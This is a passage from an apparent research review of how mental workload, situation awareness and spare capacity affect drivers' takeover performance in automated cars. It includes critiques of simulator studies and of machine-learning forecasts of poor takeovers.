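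The clearest sign that mental workload can help comes from *Measuring drivers' takeover performance in varying levels of automation* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), which tested 21 drivers in five driving modes, from manual to highly automated, with three versions of a purely mental task. Highly automated driving made the takeover worse than manual driving on several measures, including reaction time, lane keeping and minimum time to collision. But in the highly automated condition, a demanding mental task improved drivers' longitudinal safety (their speed and distance to whatever is ahead) and made them better at following instructions. Lu and colleagues suggest that automation had left drivers underloaded and that the task raised their load to a moderate level.

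The reported benefit does not extend to lane keeping. This fits Zeeb and colleagues' finding that mental load interferes with steering more than with braking, although one experiment with 21 drivers is weak evidence.

Azimi and colleagues also argue that underload is a problem. Their drivers rated takeovers with no prior task as the most demanding. After the 2-back, they rated mental demand 1.3 points lower than the no-task average of 3.9, and also reported less effort and frustration. The researchers suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is tiring, and that a task gives drivers something definite to do. They also suggest that drivers may have neglected the 2-back and watched the road. In that case, the task did not load them as intended, which would explain why it did not affect their driving.

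The skin measurements may not support the first explanation, even though drivers had fewer bursts of skin conductance with a task (about two with the 2-back, compared with five without). The number of bursts per minute did not differ significantly, and drivers may have had more bursts without a task only because the researchers recorded them for longer. Dividing the number of bursts by the number per minute suggests that the recordings lasted about 90 seconds without a task and about 45 with the 2-back.

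In the counting experiment, by contrast, the drivers who only watched the road took over sooner than the drivers who were counting, even though they had little to do for 20 minutes and their hearts beat slightly slower than at the start. Perhaps the 20 minutes were too short, and the takeovers too frequent, for underload to set in. Counting backwards without a break may also be more than a moderate load.

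A fair test would need a long, uneventful drive and a single surprise takeover at the end. Researchers could randomly assign drivers to do nothing, to listen to something undemanding, or to do a hard mental task. Listening would be the most useful alternative to test, because it might keep drivers awake without taking their eyes off the road. The Department for Transport's figures on drowsiness suggest that videos and reading also keep people awake, but both cause the visual problems described above.

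### Why the results conflict

Drivers usually stop the task when the car asks them to take over. They can stop a mental task such as counting at once, and much of the load may go with it, whereas they have to put down a tablet first. Du and colleagues offered students a bonus for good n-back scores and let them end the task themselves, yet the harder version didn't delay their first steering or braking. Mental load may not always fade so quickly, though. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues in which its effects lasted for up to five minutes after the takeover.

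A long time budget can also hide the effect of a delay, because a driver who has ten seconds and starts half a second late still has plenty of time. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues compared time budgets of four and seven seconds and found no sign that the harder task worsened takeovers more when time was short.

Researchers also use "high load" for quite different comparisons. Du and colleagues compared remembering two pictures back with remembering one back, while Meteier and colleagues compared counting aloud with sitting quietly. Bueno and colleagues had drivers type what three pictures had in common and found no significant effect of workload on takeover time or quality. If takeovers get worse mostly when drivers go from no task to an easy one, experiments that compare easy tasks with hard ones will show very little effect.

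Small experiments miss real effects, and the ones they detect tend to look larger than they are. With 21 people who each do every task, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment, an effect must be at least about 0.65 standard deviations for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 36 people split into two equal groups, the effect must be almost a full standard deviation.

Researchers who test many measures will also find some effects by chance. Azimi and colleagues tested whether each of two tasks changed the effect of the hazard on seven driving measures. Four of the 14 tests were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result on average. But several of the measures describe the same braking, so the four results are not independent evidence.

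Practice may also weaken the effects. Drivers did eight takeovers in Du and colleagues' experiment and 21 in Wang and colleagues'. By the last few, they knew that a request would come and roughly what it would involve, so they may have needed less thought to respond. A driver who gets a request once a month would not have that advantage, so mental load might impair the takeover more.

### Effects by outcome

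The table groups these results by aspect of takeover quality and also shows takeover time. "None" means no significant effect, and a dash means that no result described above concerns that outcome.

| Study and number of drivers | Comparison | Takeover time | Collision risk | Response intensity | Trajectory quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly mental load** | | | | | |
| Du and colleagues (80) | 2-back vs 1-back, on a mounted tablet | None | None | None | None |
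| Meteier and colleagues (88) | Counting aloud vs watching the road | About 0.5 s longer | – | None on steering angle | – |
| Wang, Shi and colleagues (42) | Higher vs lower self-rated load | Longer | – | Lower sideways acceleration | None on lane position |
| Azimi and colleagues (38) | Conversation or 2-back vs no task | None | – | Less total braking for the crash, none on average braking | – |
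| Lu and colleagues (21) | Demanding mental task in highly automated driving | – | Better longitudinal safety | – | – |
| **Visual or manual load** | | | | | |
| Wandtner and colleagues | Visual task on a handheld device vs no task | – | More collisions | – | – |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Watching videos or playing games | – | Higher crash risk | – | – |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues (18) | Video or news vs music | Longer on average, not clearly beyond chance | – | – | – |

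## Do workload and stress predict safety better than situation awareness?

Liang and colleagues measured spare capacity and situation awareness in the same takeovers. Spare capacity better predicted how hard drivers steered, accelerated and braked, while awareness better predicted how soon they looked up and pressed the button to take control. Neither significantly improved predictions of how close the car came to a collision. The method also gave capacity an advantage, because its eye-tracking measures came from the manoeuvre itself, while those for awareness came from the 30 seconds before the takeover request.

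### Evidence that awareness helps

Several experiments link awareness to starting a takeover faster. In one by Zeeb and colleagues (2015), cited by Liang and colleagues, drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner. In another, by Clark and colleagues (2017), less aware drivers took longer to press a button to request control. Louw and colleagues' fog experiment showed that neither action makes the car safer by itself.

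There is less evidence about the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues report that van den Beukel and van der Voort (2013) and Tan and Zhang (2022) both found that more aware drivers were more successful at taking over safely. But Tan and Zhang ran their study online, so it is weak evidence about how well people physically control a car.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to raise drivers' situation awareness as well as measure it. Their 48 drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 car that sometimes missed a hazard and gave no warning, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. A windscreen display showed some drivers boxes around the objects the car had detected, showed others the car's planned path, and showed others both. The remaining drivers had no display. Drivers with a display could spot a failure when a pedestrian had no box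 or when the planned path ran straight through the hazard.

The displays improved takeovers, and the analysis suggests they did this by raising drivers' awareness. The boxes raised awareness most, while the planned path increased trust more. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers controlled which display each driver saw. But they did not control how aware each driver became, and skilled drivers may both notice more and drive better. They also split the drivers between four displays and between day and night, which left about six people in each combination.

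Situation awareness may matter less in a Level 3 takeover than when automation fails silently, because a takeover request alerts the driver to the problem, even if they were reading. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the problem without a warning.

Jia, Huang and Du (2024), in *Drivers' situational awareness of surrounding vehicles during takeovers*, studied a simulator task closer to the Level 3 case. According to Liang and colleagues' account of the study, more aware drivers did not always take over sooner, especially in complex situations. Higher awareness also did not necessarily improve takeover quality, as measured by peak acceleration, minimum time to collision and how far the car strayed on the road.

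One possible reason is that awareness sometimes leads drivers to wait. A driver who has seen a fast car coming up in the next lane may wait and brake instead of moving over at once. This is safer, but it scores worse on takeover time or peak braking.

The systematic review *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025) covers 34 empirical studies and identifies 23 factors that influence situation awareness. It sorts them into four groups: the task and system, the situation, the individual driver and the non-driving task. The review describes awareness as crucial for good takeover decisions, but its framework deals with what influences awareness, and its abstract doesn't estimate how much safer a more aware driver is.

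Drivers can also rebuild awareness after the request. In *How task demands influence driver behaviour*, awareness rose with the time budget and then levelled off, at 7 to 9 seconds for cars in a centre lane and 5 to 7 seconds for cars in a side lane. Drivers sped this up by looking less carefully at low-priority parts of the scene. A driver who knows almost nothing about the scene at the request may therefore know most of what they need a few seconds later, which would weaken any link between awareness before the request and the manoeuvre after it.

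### Nine takeovers each

Liang and colleagues recruited 57 drivers aged 18 to 72. Each did nine takeovers on a simulated two-lane motorway, one for every combination of three traffic levels (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three levels of the n-back task. The car drove itself for 30 to 60 seconds before issuing a takeover request, and drivers then had seven seconds to change lanes to avoid a crash scene. The researchers analysed 466 of the 513 takeovers, excluding the rest mostly because of incomplete questionnaires, faulty equipment, early takeovers or forgotten button presses.

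They measured each state with both ratings and eye tracking:

| State | Ratings after each takeover | Eye-tracking measures |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Understanding, spare attention, alertness before the request, and ability to anticipate the steps needed | 13 measures from the 30 seconds before the request |
| Spare capacity | Capability (such as reacting, adjusting speed and changing lanes) minus demand (mental, visual and time pressure) | 12 measures from the request to the end of the lane change |

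Next, they trained models to predict each outcome using XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The baseline model used 14 driver traits, including age, experience and driving style. The other models added awareness, spare capacity or both. If adding a state reduces the prediction error, that state contains useful information that the traits lack.

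The main measure of error was the root mean square error:

RMSE = √(Σ(predicted − actual)² ÷ n)

Here n is the number of predictions. The result is in the same units as the outcome, and large misses count more than small ones. The table shows the baseline error and how much it changed with each addition. In the columns for awareness and spare capacity alone, a dagger marks a significant improvement over traits.

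| Outcome | Error with traits alone | Awareness added | Spare capacity added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button (s) | 0.68 | −9.2%† | −2.8% | −10.5% |
| Time until eyes on road (s) | 0.70 | −9.7%† | −1.2% | −10.0% |
| Takeover time (s) | 1.31 | −5.6%† | −11.8%† | −14.0% |
| Minimum time to collision (s) | 1.04 | +0.8% | −3.0% | −3.0% |
| Peak steering angle (degrees) | 20.5 | −3.4% | −10.0%† | −9.1% |
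| Peak acceleration (m/s²) | 1.62 | −0.7% | −13.9%† | −13.3% |
| Peak deceleration (m/s²) | 3.39 | −2.6% | −13.1%† | −13.0% |
| Perceived risk of a crash (1 to 5) | 1.13 | −13.0%† | −25.9%† | −26.3% |
| Satisfaction with own performance (1 to 5) | 1.04 | −16.3%† | −37.1%† | −36.8% |
| Change wanted in the time budget (−1 to 1) | 0.23 | −0.3% | −3.9% | −4.3% |

These improvements are small in absolute terms. Awareness reduced the error for the button press by 0.06 seconds, and spare capacity reduced it for takeover time by 0.15 seconds. Even with spare capacity included, the typical error for peak deceleration was still 2.9 m/s², roughly the difference between firm braking at 4 m/s² and an emergency stop at 7 m/s².

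The combined models allow a version of the test between Endsley and Fuller, and capacity still helps predict the manoeuvre once the model includes awareness. Adding capacity to a model with awareness reduced the error by 8.9% for takeover time, 5.9% for steering, 12.6% for acceleration and 10.7% for deceleration. Adding awareness to a model with capacity reduced the error for takeover time by only 2.5%, which was not significant, and slightly increased the other three errors.

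The pattern reverses for drivers' first reactions. Adding awareness to a model that already included capacity reduced the error by 7.9% for the button press and 8.9% for the time until drivers looked at the road. Liang and colleagues conclude that awareness governs these reflexive responses, while capacity matters more once drivers have to assess the scene and act.

### No clear predictor of collision risk

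Minimum time to collision was the outcome closest to collision risk, and neither state significantly improved its prediction. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other kinds of tree-based model, random forest and LightGBM. The three methods did not even agree on whether the additions helped:

| Model | Awareness added | Spare capacity added |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | +0.8% | −3.0% |
| Random forest | −1.7% | +2.6% |
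| LightGBM | +3.9% | −3.5% |

By contrast, spare capacity reduced the error for peak deceleration by 13% to 14% with all three methods. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to XGBoost, but the methods all used the same takeovers, so their agreement does not count as a replication.

Liang and colleagues say that driver traits mostly determine minimum time to collision. Their comparison does not include a model that predicts the average for every driver, so it cannot show whether traits explain much of the variation or hardly any.

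Spare capacity could be related to harsh braking but not to collision risk because the braking kept that risk down. In Fuller's theory, drivers who feel overloaded slow down to make the task easier. If the drivers in Liang and colleagues' study did that, those with little spare capacity would have braked harder, making their takeovers less comfortable, but kept about as much distance from the crash scene as the others.

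### Measured during the manoeuvre

Drivers rated their capability and the task's demands after they had finished. Someone who has just braked violently is likely to rate their ability to adjust their speed as low, so the rating predicts harsh braking partly because the driver remembers braking that way. The 37% improvement for satisfaction is even less surprising, since asking how capable people felt during a takeover is close to asking how satisfied they were with it.

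Drivers also rated their awareness after the takeover, so hindsight could have influenced both sets of ratings. The eye-tracking measures of awareness were recorded before the takeover request, so the manoeuvre could not have influenced them. But it could have influenced the eye-tracking measures of capacity, which were recorded during the same seconds as the steering, acceleration and braking they were supposed to predict.

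Side-mirror glances can be part of the manoeuvre they are used to predict. In the models that used only the significant predictors, these glances accounted for about 58% of the predictors' total importance for peak steering and 71% for peak acceleration. But a driver might brake almost to a standstill behind the crash scene, watch the mirror for several seconds and then accelerate hard into a gap. The data for this takeover would show a long time looking in the mirrors, hard braking and hard acceleration. The glances would help to describe the manoeuvre, but they could not be used to predict it in advance, since some of the braking came before them.

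Mirror glances also count towards both states. More glances at the rear-view mirror before the request indicate higher awareness, but Liang and colleagues treat more time on the side mirrors after the request as a sign of lower spare capacity. Yet drivers check a side mirror before changing lanes to find out whether the lane is free, which is situation awareness in the ordinary sense. Some of the predictive power credited to capacity may therefore come from awareness that drivers gained during the takeover.

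Traffic could also explain part of the result. The researchers varied it from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre but did not include it in the models' inputs. Drivers can move over at once on an empty road, but in traffic they may have to brake, keep checking the mirrors and accelerate into a gap, and they will probably rate the task as more demanding. Spare capacity could then predict harsh driving simply because it indicates how busy the road was. Adding traffic density to the baseline model would test this.

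The baseline has a similar problem, because drivers filled in the trait questionnaire after all nine takeovers. Besides general questions about age and experience, the questionnaire included statements such as "I reacted to takeover requests fast" and "I nearly crashed due to misjudging my distances from other cars". The answers partly describe how the experiment had gone, so a model that uses them to predict minimum time to collision is not based only on stable traits.

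Agrawal and Peeta's experiment had the same imbalance in timing, since they measured awareness before the takeover request and the rise in heart rate after it. In both experiments, the state measured closer to the manoeuvre seemed to matter more for it.

### Which part of awareness helped?

The awareness measures that predicted drivers' first reactions were mostly about attention and alertness. For the button press, the most important predictors were, in order, how alert drivers said they had been before the request, how many times they had looked at the road, and how much spare attention they reported. For the time drivers took to look at the road, the number of earlier looks accounted for 46% of the predictors' importance. People who keep glancing at the road during automated driving may look up quickly out of habit, whether or not they understand the traffic.

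Drivers' ratings of understanding and anticipation were not among the significant predictors of either reaction. These correspond to comprehension and projection, the two higher levels of Endsley's model, which distinguish awareness from merely looking. The result is therefore better evidence that attentive drivers react quickly than that drivers who understand the scene react quickly.

Spare attention is also hard to classify. Liang and colleagues adapted it from SART, the awareness questionnaire with workload-like items. They calculated it as attention supply minus attention demand, which closely resembles the formula for spare capacity. A driver who finds the traffic exhausting will probably score low on both, even though one is treated as a measure of awareness and the other as a competing predictor.

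### Did the models face new drivers?

Researchers normally test a predictive model on data they did not use to train it. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth and repeat until each part has been the test set. Liang and colleagues say they repeated ten-fold cross-validation 100 times to calculate the importance of each predictor. They do not say whether they kept all of a driver's takeovers in the same part.

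Splitting the takeovers at random into training and test data would have given the models an unrealistic advantage. Each driver contributed about eight takeovers to the analysis, so when one was in the test data, six or seven of the others would typically have been in the training data. A driver's traits are the same in every takeover, so a combination such as 43 years old, 6,000 kilometres a year and low trust in automation can identify the driver. The model can then base its prediction on how that person drove in other takeovers. It might therefore predict well for these 57 people but badly for a new driver.

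This would probably inflate the traits-only model's performance most. If a driver tends to leave a similar margin every time, a model that can identify the driver from their traits will predict minimum time to collision fairly well, leaving little for awareness or capacity to add. The lack of improvement on that outcome may therefore partly reflect how the researchers split the data. A stricter test would keep each driver's takeovers on the same side of the split, as Liu did with the stress-recognition models. It is hard to say how that would change the overall comparison, because ratings also reflect personal habits, and some people always rate themselves generously.

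Repeating the cross-validation can also make p-values far too small. Suppose that one model's error is lower than another's by 0.03 on average, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the test parts. A simple test divides the average by its standard error:

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √n)

With ten test parts, t is 0.95, well below the value of about 2 that usually counts as significant. If the researchers reshuffle the same data 100 times and treat the 1,000 results as independent, t rises to 9.5. Another 100 reshuffles would raise it to 13.4, even though the drivers and takeovers would be the same. Repetition makes the average for this set of data more precise, but it does not reduce uncertainty about what other drivers would do. The Bonferroni method, which Liang and colleagues used to correct for the number of comparisons, does not solve this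 problem.

At least some of their p-values appear to come from counting the same people repeatedly. For gender as a predictor of whether drivers wanted more time, the adjusted p-value is about 10⁻⁴⁹. About 24 of the 57 participants were women. Even if every man had asked for more time than every woman, randomly reassigning the genders would reproduce that split about once in 10¹⁶ attempts, so an experiment with 57 people cannot support a p-value as small as 10⁻⁴⁹.

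The comparisons between whole models may be less affected, since improvements of about 3% were not statistically significant. The error reductions in the table are more informative than the p-values, though they also depend on how the researchers split the data.

### Where stress comes in

Liang and colleagues present their findings as consistent with Agrawal and Peeta's on stress and with those of a 2024 study by Liu, Wu and colleagues on cognitive load. But these states can vary separately, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

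The closest thing to a stress measure in Liang and colleagues' experiment was a scale for an "anxious takeover style", with statements such as "I felt nervous when I was taking over car control". They counted it as a driver trait, so it was part of the baseline against which they compared awareness and capacity. Less anxious drivers tended to have longer minimum times to collision, which fits the idea that stress makes takeovers more dangerous. But drivers completed the scale after all nine takeovers, so near misses may have made them nervous.

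The experiment therefore cannot show whether stress predicts safety better than awareness does. Testing that would require a separate measure of stress, taken before each takeover request and added to the models in the same way as awareness and spare capacity.

### Load can reduce awareness

Comparing workload with awareness makes less sense if one affects the other. Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of mental demands on situation awareness during platooning*, tested whether mental load makes people less aware while a car drives itself. Their 33 participants sat in the third of five simulated cars travelling at 120 km/h, about 0.3 seconds apart. Each person did three 40-minute runs and was told to watch the road and intervene in a critical situation.

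In one run, the participants had no extra task. In the other two, they had a spoken 2-back task with a new letter every 15 seconds, which was optional in one run and compulsory in the other. They also spent alternate two-minute periods saying aloud whatever they were thinking, and software analysed the topics.

As mental demand increased, people talked less about driving and more about remembering letters. If a passage of speech mentioned overtaking, there was a 48% probability that it came from the run with no letters, 30% that it came from the run where remembering them was optional, and 21% that it came from the run where it was compulsory. Heikoop and colleagues conclude that mental demand alone reduces awareness, even when drivers are free to look at the road.

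Much of that difference may come from how much people talked. The software identified 2,755 concepts in the run with no letters, 2,194 in the optional run and 1,640 in the compulsory run. If overtaking had made up the same share of the talk in every run, the probabilities would have been roughly 42%, 33% and 25%. Overtaking's actual share fell only from 3% to 2%. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that reporting the letters probably interfered with thinking aloud, so people may have noticed things without mentioning them.

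Among the 20 people with usable eye-tracking data, the horizontal spread of gaze did not differ significantly between runs. They may have looked at the traffic without taking it in, or taken it in and said less about it. Participants could not take over driving in the simulator, so the experiment cannot show whether a loss of awareness would have affected their driving.

Other evidence on whether load reduces situation awareness is mixed. In a manual driving experiment by Rogers and colleagues (2011), cited by Heikoop and colleagues, spoken navigation instructions reduced comprehension and anticipation, and a visual task impaired perception as well. Du and colleagues found that drivers took longer to look up after the harder memory task, which also suggests that load reduces awareness. However, Meteier and colleagues found no effect of their counting task on awareness ratings.

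Traffic and time pressure can affect awareness as well as workload. In *Understanding drivers' situation awareness*, a study of 39 people, traffic density, road type and the time available all affected scores on SART and on SAGAT, which checks what drivers know. A busy road may therefore raise workload, lower awareness and make the manoeuvre harder at the same time.

### Why a direct comparison can mislead

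If load reduces awareness, a model that includes both can understate the harm done by load. Suppose that raising load by one standard deviation lowers awareness by 0.5 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of awareness improves safety by 0.4. Suppose also that load does a further 0.1 of harm directly, for instance by making steering less precise. Then:

total effect of load = −0.1 + (−0.5 × 0.4) = −0.3

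In a model that included both awareness and load, their coefficients would be 0.4 and −0.1, so awareness would look four times as important. Yet reducing load by one standard deviation would improve safety by 0.3, mostly by making the driver more aware.

Poor measurement can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose instead that load harms safety only by reducing awareness, with the same effects of load on awareness (−0.5) and awareness on safety (0.4), but that half of the variation in the awareness scores is noise. A model that includes both load and the awareness scores would give awareness a coefficient of only 0.24 and load a coefficient of −0.11. Load would seem to harm safety directly only because it provides information about the driver's true awareness that the noisy scores miss.

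Liang and colleagues say they did not examine the correlation between awareness and spare capacity, so it is unclear how much either problem affected their results. An experiment could avoid much of the difficulty by controlling both states. *Impact of the driver's visual engagement on situation awareness and takeover quality* used a suitable method for awareness, varying how long drivers spent on another task between periods of watching the road. Researchers could add a spoken task that is easy for some drivers and hard for others. Some drivers would then have seen the road but be mentally busy, while others would have spare mental capacity but not have seen the road.

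### The case for awareness

One could argue that Liang and colleagues measured situation awareness too early. A driver changing lanes needs to know that the next lane is free, but may have learned this only a second before moving. The experiment did not test this knowledge at the moment of the lane change. Researchers could test it with the SAGAT method in separate takeovers that they stop at that moment.

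The outcomes also didn't separately record how close drivers came to vehicles in the next lane, even though awareness should help drivers avoid them. A driver who changes lanes smoothly without looking will have low peak steering and braking and a comfortable distance from the crash scene, even if another car has to make an emergency stop. Some drivers in Loosveld's simulator did this.

Drivers' own judgments would not reveal the problem either. In Liang and colleagues' data, drivers who checked the side mirrors only briefly and were confident and comfortable with risk tended to be more satisfied with their takeovers. Some may have been skilled enough to need only a glance, but others may have been satisfied because they didn't notice they had cut off another car.

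### The case for spare capacity

A driver can understand the situation and still be unable to respond in time. By the end of a seven-second takeover, most drivers have probably seen the obstacle, so differences in their performance may come from how well they can judge a gap, change speed and steer at once. This would explain why awareness did not reliably improve takeover quality in Jia and colleagues' study, and why capacity still improved predictions after Liang and colleagues accounted for awareness.

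The demands of the road are more clearly linked to collision risk than a mental task performed before the takeover request. In *How task demands influence driver behaviour*, more complex traffic reduced the minimum time to collision. A driver can stop doing an n-back task when the alarm sounds but still has to deal with the traffic. On this view, the load that matters is the load during the takeover, so it makes sense to measure it then. However, that measurement is not a forecast, because the driver is already committed to the manoeuvre.

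*Examining the Role of Driver Perception in Takeover Time* (2024), an earlier paper from the same research group, found that drivers generally took longer to take over as their perceived spare capacity fell. But they also took considerably longer when they saw the task as undemanding and themselves as highly capable, perhaps because they saw no need to hurry. A system that treated every slow response as a sign of overload would then misjudge some of the drivers who were coping best.

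## Can a car predict a poor takeover from the driver's state?

In simulators, models can identify some poor takeovers in advance, but they miss many and would probably raise more false alarms than correct ones. Making a useful forecast is harder than finding a statistical link because the forecast can use only data available by the time the car issues the takeover request, and it has to work for drivers whose data the designers never had.

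Several of the links in earlier sections can't be used for prediction because the measurements come too late. For example, the rise in heart rate that Agrawal and Peeta linked to lower scores happens after the warning. *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) used 57 drivers' ratings of their spare capacity to predict takeover time. Adding 13 driver traits, such as age and driving style, did not significantly improve the model's accuracy. The researchers suggest that monitoring a driver's mental state may be more useful than profiling the driver. But the drivers gave their ratings after each takeover. A car would have to estimate spare capacity beforehand from its sensors, which would add error.

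### From three seconds of signals to a forecast

In *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built a forecasting system that works within both limits. They pooled data from their experiments with 102 and 40 students, which left 828 usable takeovers by 129 people. All the students had been doing an n-back task on a tablet.

The system makes its forecast from a time window covering the last three seconds before the takeover request. It reduces the data to 37 numbers, called features. Most are measures of the driver, such as average heart rate, the largest burst of skin conductance and the share of time spent looking at the road. Three describe the situation: whether there was oncoming traffic, whether the time budget was short or long, and whether the driver had to change lanes or stay in lane.

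Each takeover also needs a label for the system to learn from. Du and colleagues labelled a takeover bad if it ended in a collision or if any one measure was more than two standard deviations worse than average. The measures were takeover time, peak acceleration and, depending on the event, either minimum time to collision or how much the car's position on the road varied. This rule labelled 109 takeovers bad and 719 good. It could count a takeover as bad if it was slow but safe, or if the driver braked hard to prevent a crash.

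The researchers trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to tell the two labels apart. Each tree labels a takeover by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features. Each tree learns from a different random sample of takeovers and chooses each test from a few randomly selected features, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The forest predicts the label that most trees chose. Because bad takeovers were rare, a forest could have done well in training by labeling nearly every takeover good. To discourage this, the researchers deleted 300 good takeovers from the training data and added artificial bad ones that resembled the real ones.

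For the test, they used ten-fold cross-validation and kept each student's takeovers together, so the forest never saw a test driver's other takeovers.

It was right 84.3% of the time. That sounds good, but a system that called every takeover good would have been right 86.8% of the time. Two other measures are more informative:

precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms

sensitivity (or recall) = correct alarms ÷ all bad takeovers

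Du and colleagues report a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 63.9%. These figures are compatible with the accuracy only if each is an average of the values for bad and good takeovers. On that assumption, they imply that the random forest caught about 39 of the 109 bad takeovers (36%) and raised about 60 false alarms.

The length of the window made little difference. The researchers tried every length from 1 to 30 seconds, and accuracy averaged 82.8%. Choosing the best of 30 lengths after seeing the test results makes the system look slightly more accurate than it is. Three seconds is also too short to measure heart rate variability reliably.

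### What do the driver's signals add?

Du and colleagues also tested the forest with some of its inputs removed. The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from each version's accuracy and F1-score, which combines precision and recall.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Bad takeovers caught, out of 109 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always forecast "good") | 86.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Situation only | 75.8% | About 50 | About 145 |
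| Driver's signals only | 77.0% | About 35 | About 115 |
| Situation and eye tracking | 81.8% | About 40 | About 80 |
| Everything | 84.3% | About 40 | About 60 |

Adding the driver's signals seems to have made a larger share of the alarms correct without catching more bad takeovers. When the random forest used only information about the situation, about one in four of its alarms was correct. When it used everything, about two in five were correct, but it caught fewer bad takeovers. Adding heart and skin signals to eye tracking removed about 20 more false alarms. A fairer comparison would adjust each version to catch the same number of bad takeovers, then count the false alarms.

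The researchers also scrambled one feature at a time to see how much accuracy fell. Three measures of skin conductance mattered most, followed by how much the driver's gaze moved up and down and the type of manoeuvre. The time budget came ninth, and traffic was not in the top 16. When they added features one by one, from most to least important, accuracy levelled off at about 16 features. Such rankings are only a rough guide, because related features can contain much of the same information. For example, scrambling average heart rate reduces accuracy little if the forest still has the average time between beats.

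The experiment can't show how much the signals add beyond knowing the driver's task, because everyone did the same kind of task. The forest's inputs also didn't include whether the driver was doing the 1-back or the harder 2-back, so the signals may partly have reflected task difficulty. A real car could detect some tasks directly, by checking what is playing on its own screen or using a camera to distinguish phone use from conversation.

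Physiological signals may also predict takeover quality only indirectly. In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues analysed signals from the two minutes before each takeover request in an experiment with 42 drivers. Heart, breathing, skin and eye measures were related to takeover quality only through the drivers' workload and their trust in the automation. Drivers who trusted the automation more had better takeovers. Drivers rated their workload and trust after the takeover, though the researchers told them to answer about the time before it.

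### Drivers the model has never met

The clearest evidence that forecasts may not transfer between people comes from *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026). Four men wore a wristband in a partially automated Toyota Prius, and a neural network sorted 30-second stretches of their signals into four levels of awareness. The network was right 92.7% of the time when it was trained and tested on the same driver, but only about 54% of the time when it was trained on three drivers and tested on the fourth. Always guessing a driver's most common level would have been right 31% to 36% of the time, so the network had learned a little that applied across drivers.

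The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the 92.7% is too high. A new stretch began every three seconds, so neighbouring stretches shared 27 of their 30 seconds. The researchers assigned stretches to the training and test data at random, with 70% going to training. A typical test stretch had a 91% chance of at least one immediate neighbour being in the training data. The network could therefore do well by matching test stretches to training stretches that overlapped them. A fairer test would be to train the network on one journey and test it on another.

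Even a personal model that worked well would recognise only the driver's state, because one driver has too few bad takeovers for a model to learn from. Someone who takes over once a month and does it badly 5% of the time has one bad takeover every 20 months on average. A car could learn its owner's usual heart rate in a week, but it would need data from other people to learn to recognise a bad takeover.

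Published accuracy figures are hard to compare unless researchers explain how they separated the training and test data. In *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021) sorted takeovers into three levels of quality, measured only by how far the car moved sideways. They used data from the ten seconds before each takeover request, a questionnaire on stress and workload, and data from the car. *Takeover quality prediction based on driver physiological state of different cognitive tasks* (2023) used a method based on decision trees and tried four time windows.

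| Model | Drivers | Forecast | Accuracy | How they split the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 129 | Good or bad takeover | 84% | By driver |
| Pakdamanian and colleagues | 17 | Three levels of takeover quality | 83% | Paper describes both a random split and grouping by driver |
| *Takeover quality prediction* | 30 | Several levels of takeover quality | 85–90% | Not stated in the abstract |
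| Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues, same driver | 4 | Four levels of awareness | 93% | At random, with overlapping stretches |
| Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues, new driver | 4 | Four levels of awareness | 54% | By driver |

Wu, Nartey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 studies in *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* and found that only 12 directly concerned Level 3 driving. While 45% of the studies reported accuracy, only 28% reported sensitivity and 22% reported F1-scores, so readers often can't tell whether a system caught the rare dangerous cases. The review also found no standard public dataset of Level 3 takeovers for comparing systems. *ViE-Take* lists two earlier public datasets of drivers' signals, with only 28 and 20 participants.

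Systems also need usable data. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used pupil size and eye movements from the five seconds before a takeover to predict drivers' reaction times. They analysed only 108 of 168 trials, from 27 of their 42 drivers. A car still has to hand over control to drivers whose eyes the tracker cannot follow, even though researchers can leave them out of a study.

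### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alarms if poor takeovers are rare. Suppose that 5% of takeovers are poor, and that a detector has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Specificity is the share of good takeovers for which it correctly raises no alarm. In 1,000 takeovers, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor takeovers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
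| Good takeovers | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms, about one in six, are correct. The detector is 80% accurate overall, but one that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few extra poor takeovers. Raising sensitivity to 95% would make one alarm in five correct, while raising specificity to 95% would make almost half correct.

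This problem can be harder to see in experiments that make failure common. Schnebelen and colleagues predicted whether drivers would crash from tests of attention and mental control taken outside the simulator. The best model had a sensitivity of 60.4% and a specificity of 79.4%. Its accuracy of 70.8% implies that about 45% of the takeovers failed, so roughly 71% of its alarms would have been right. If only 5% of takeovers failed, about 13% of its alarms would be right.

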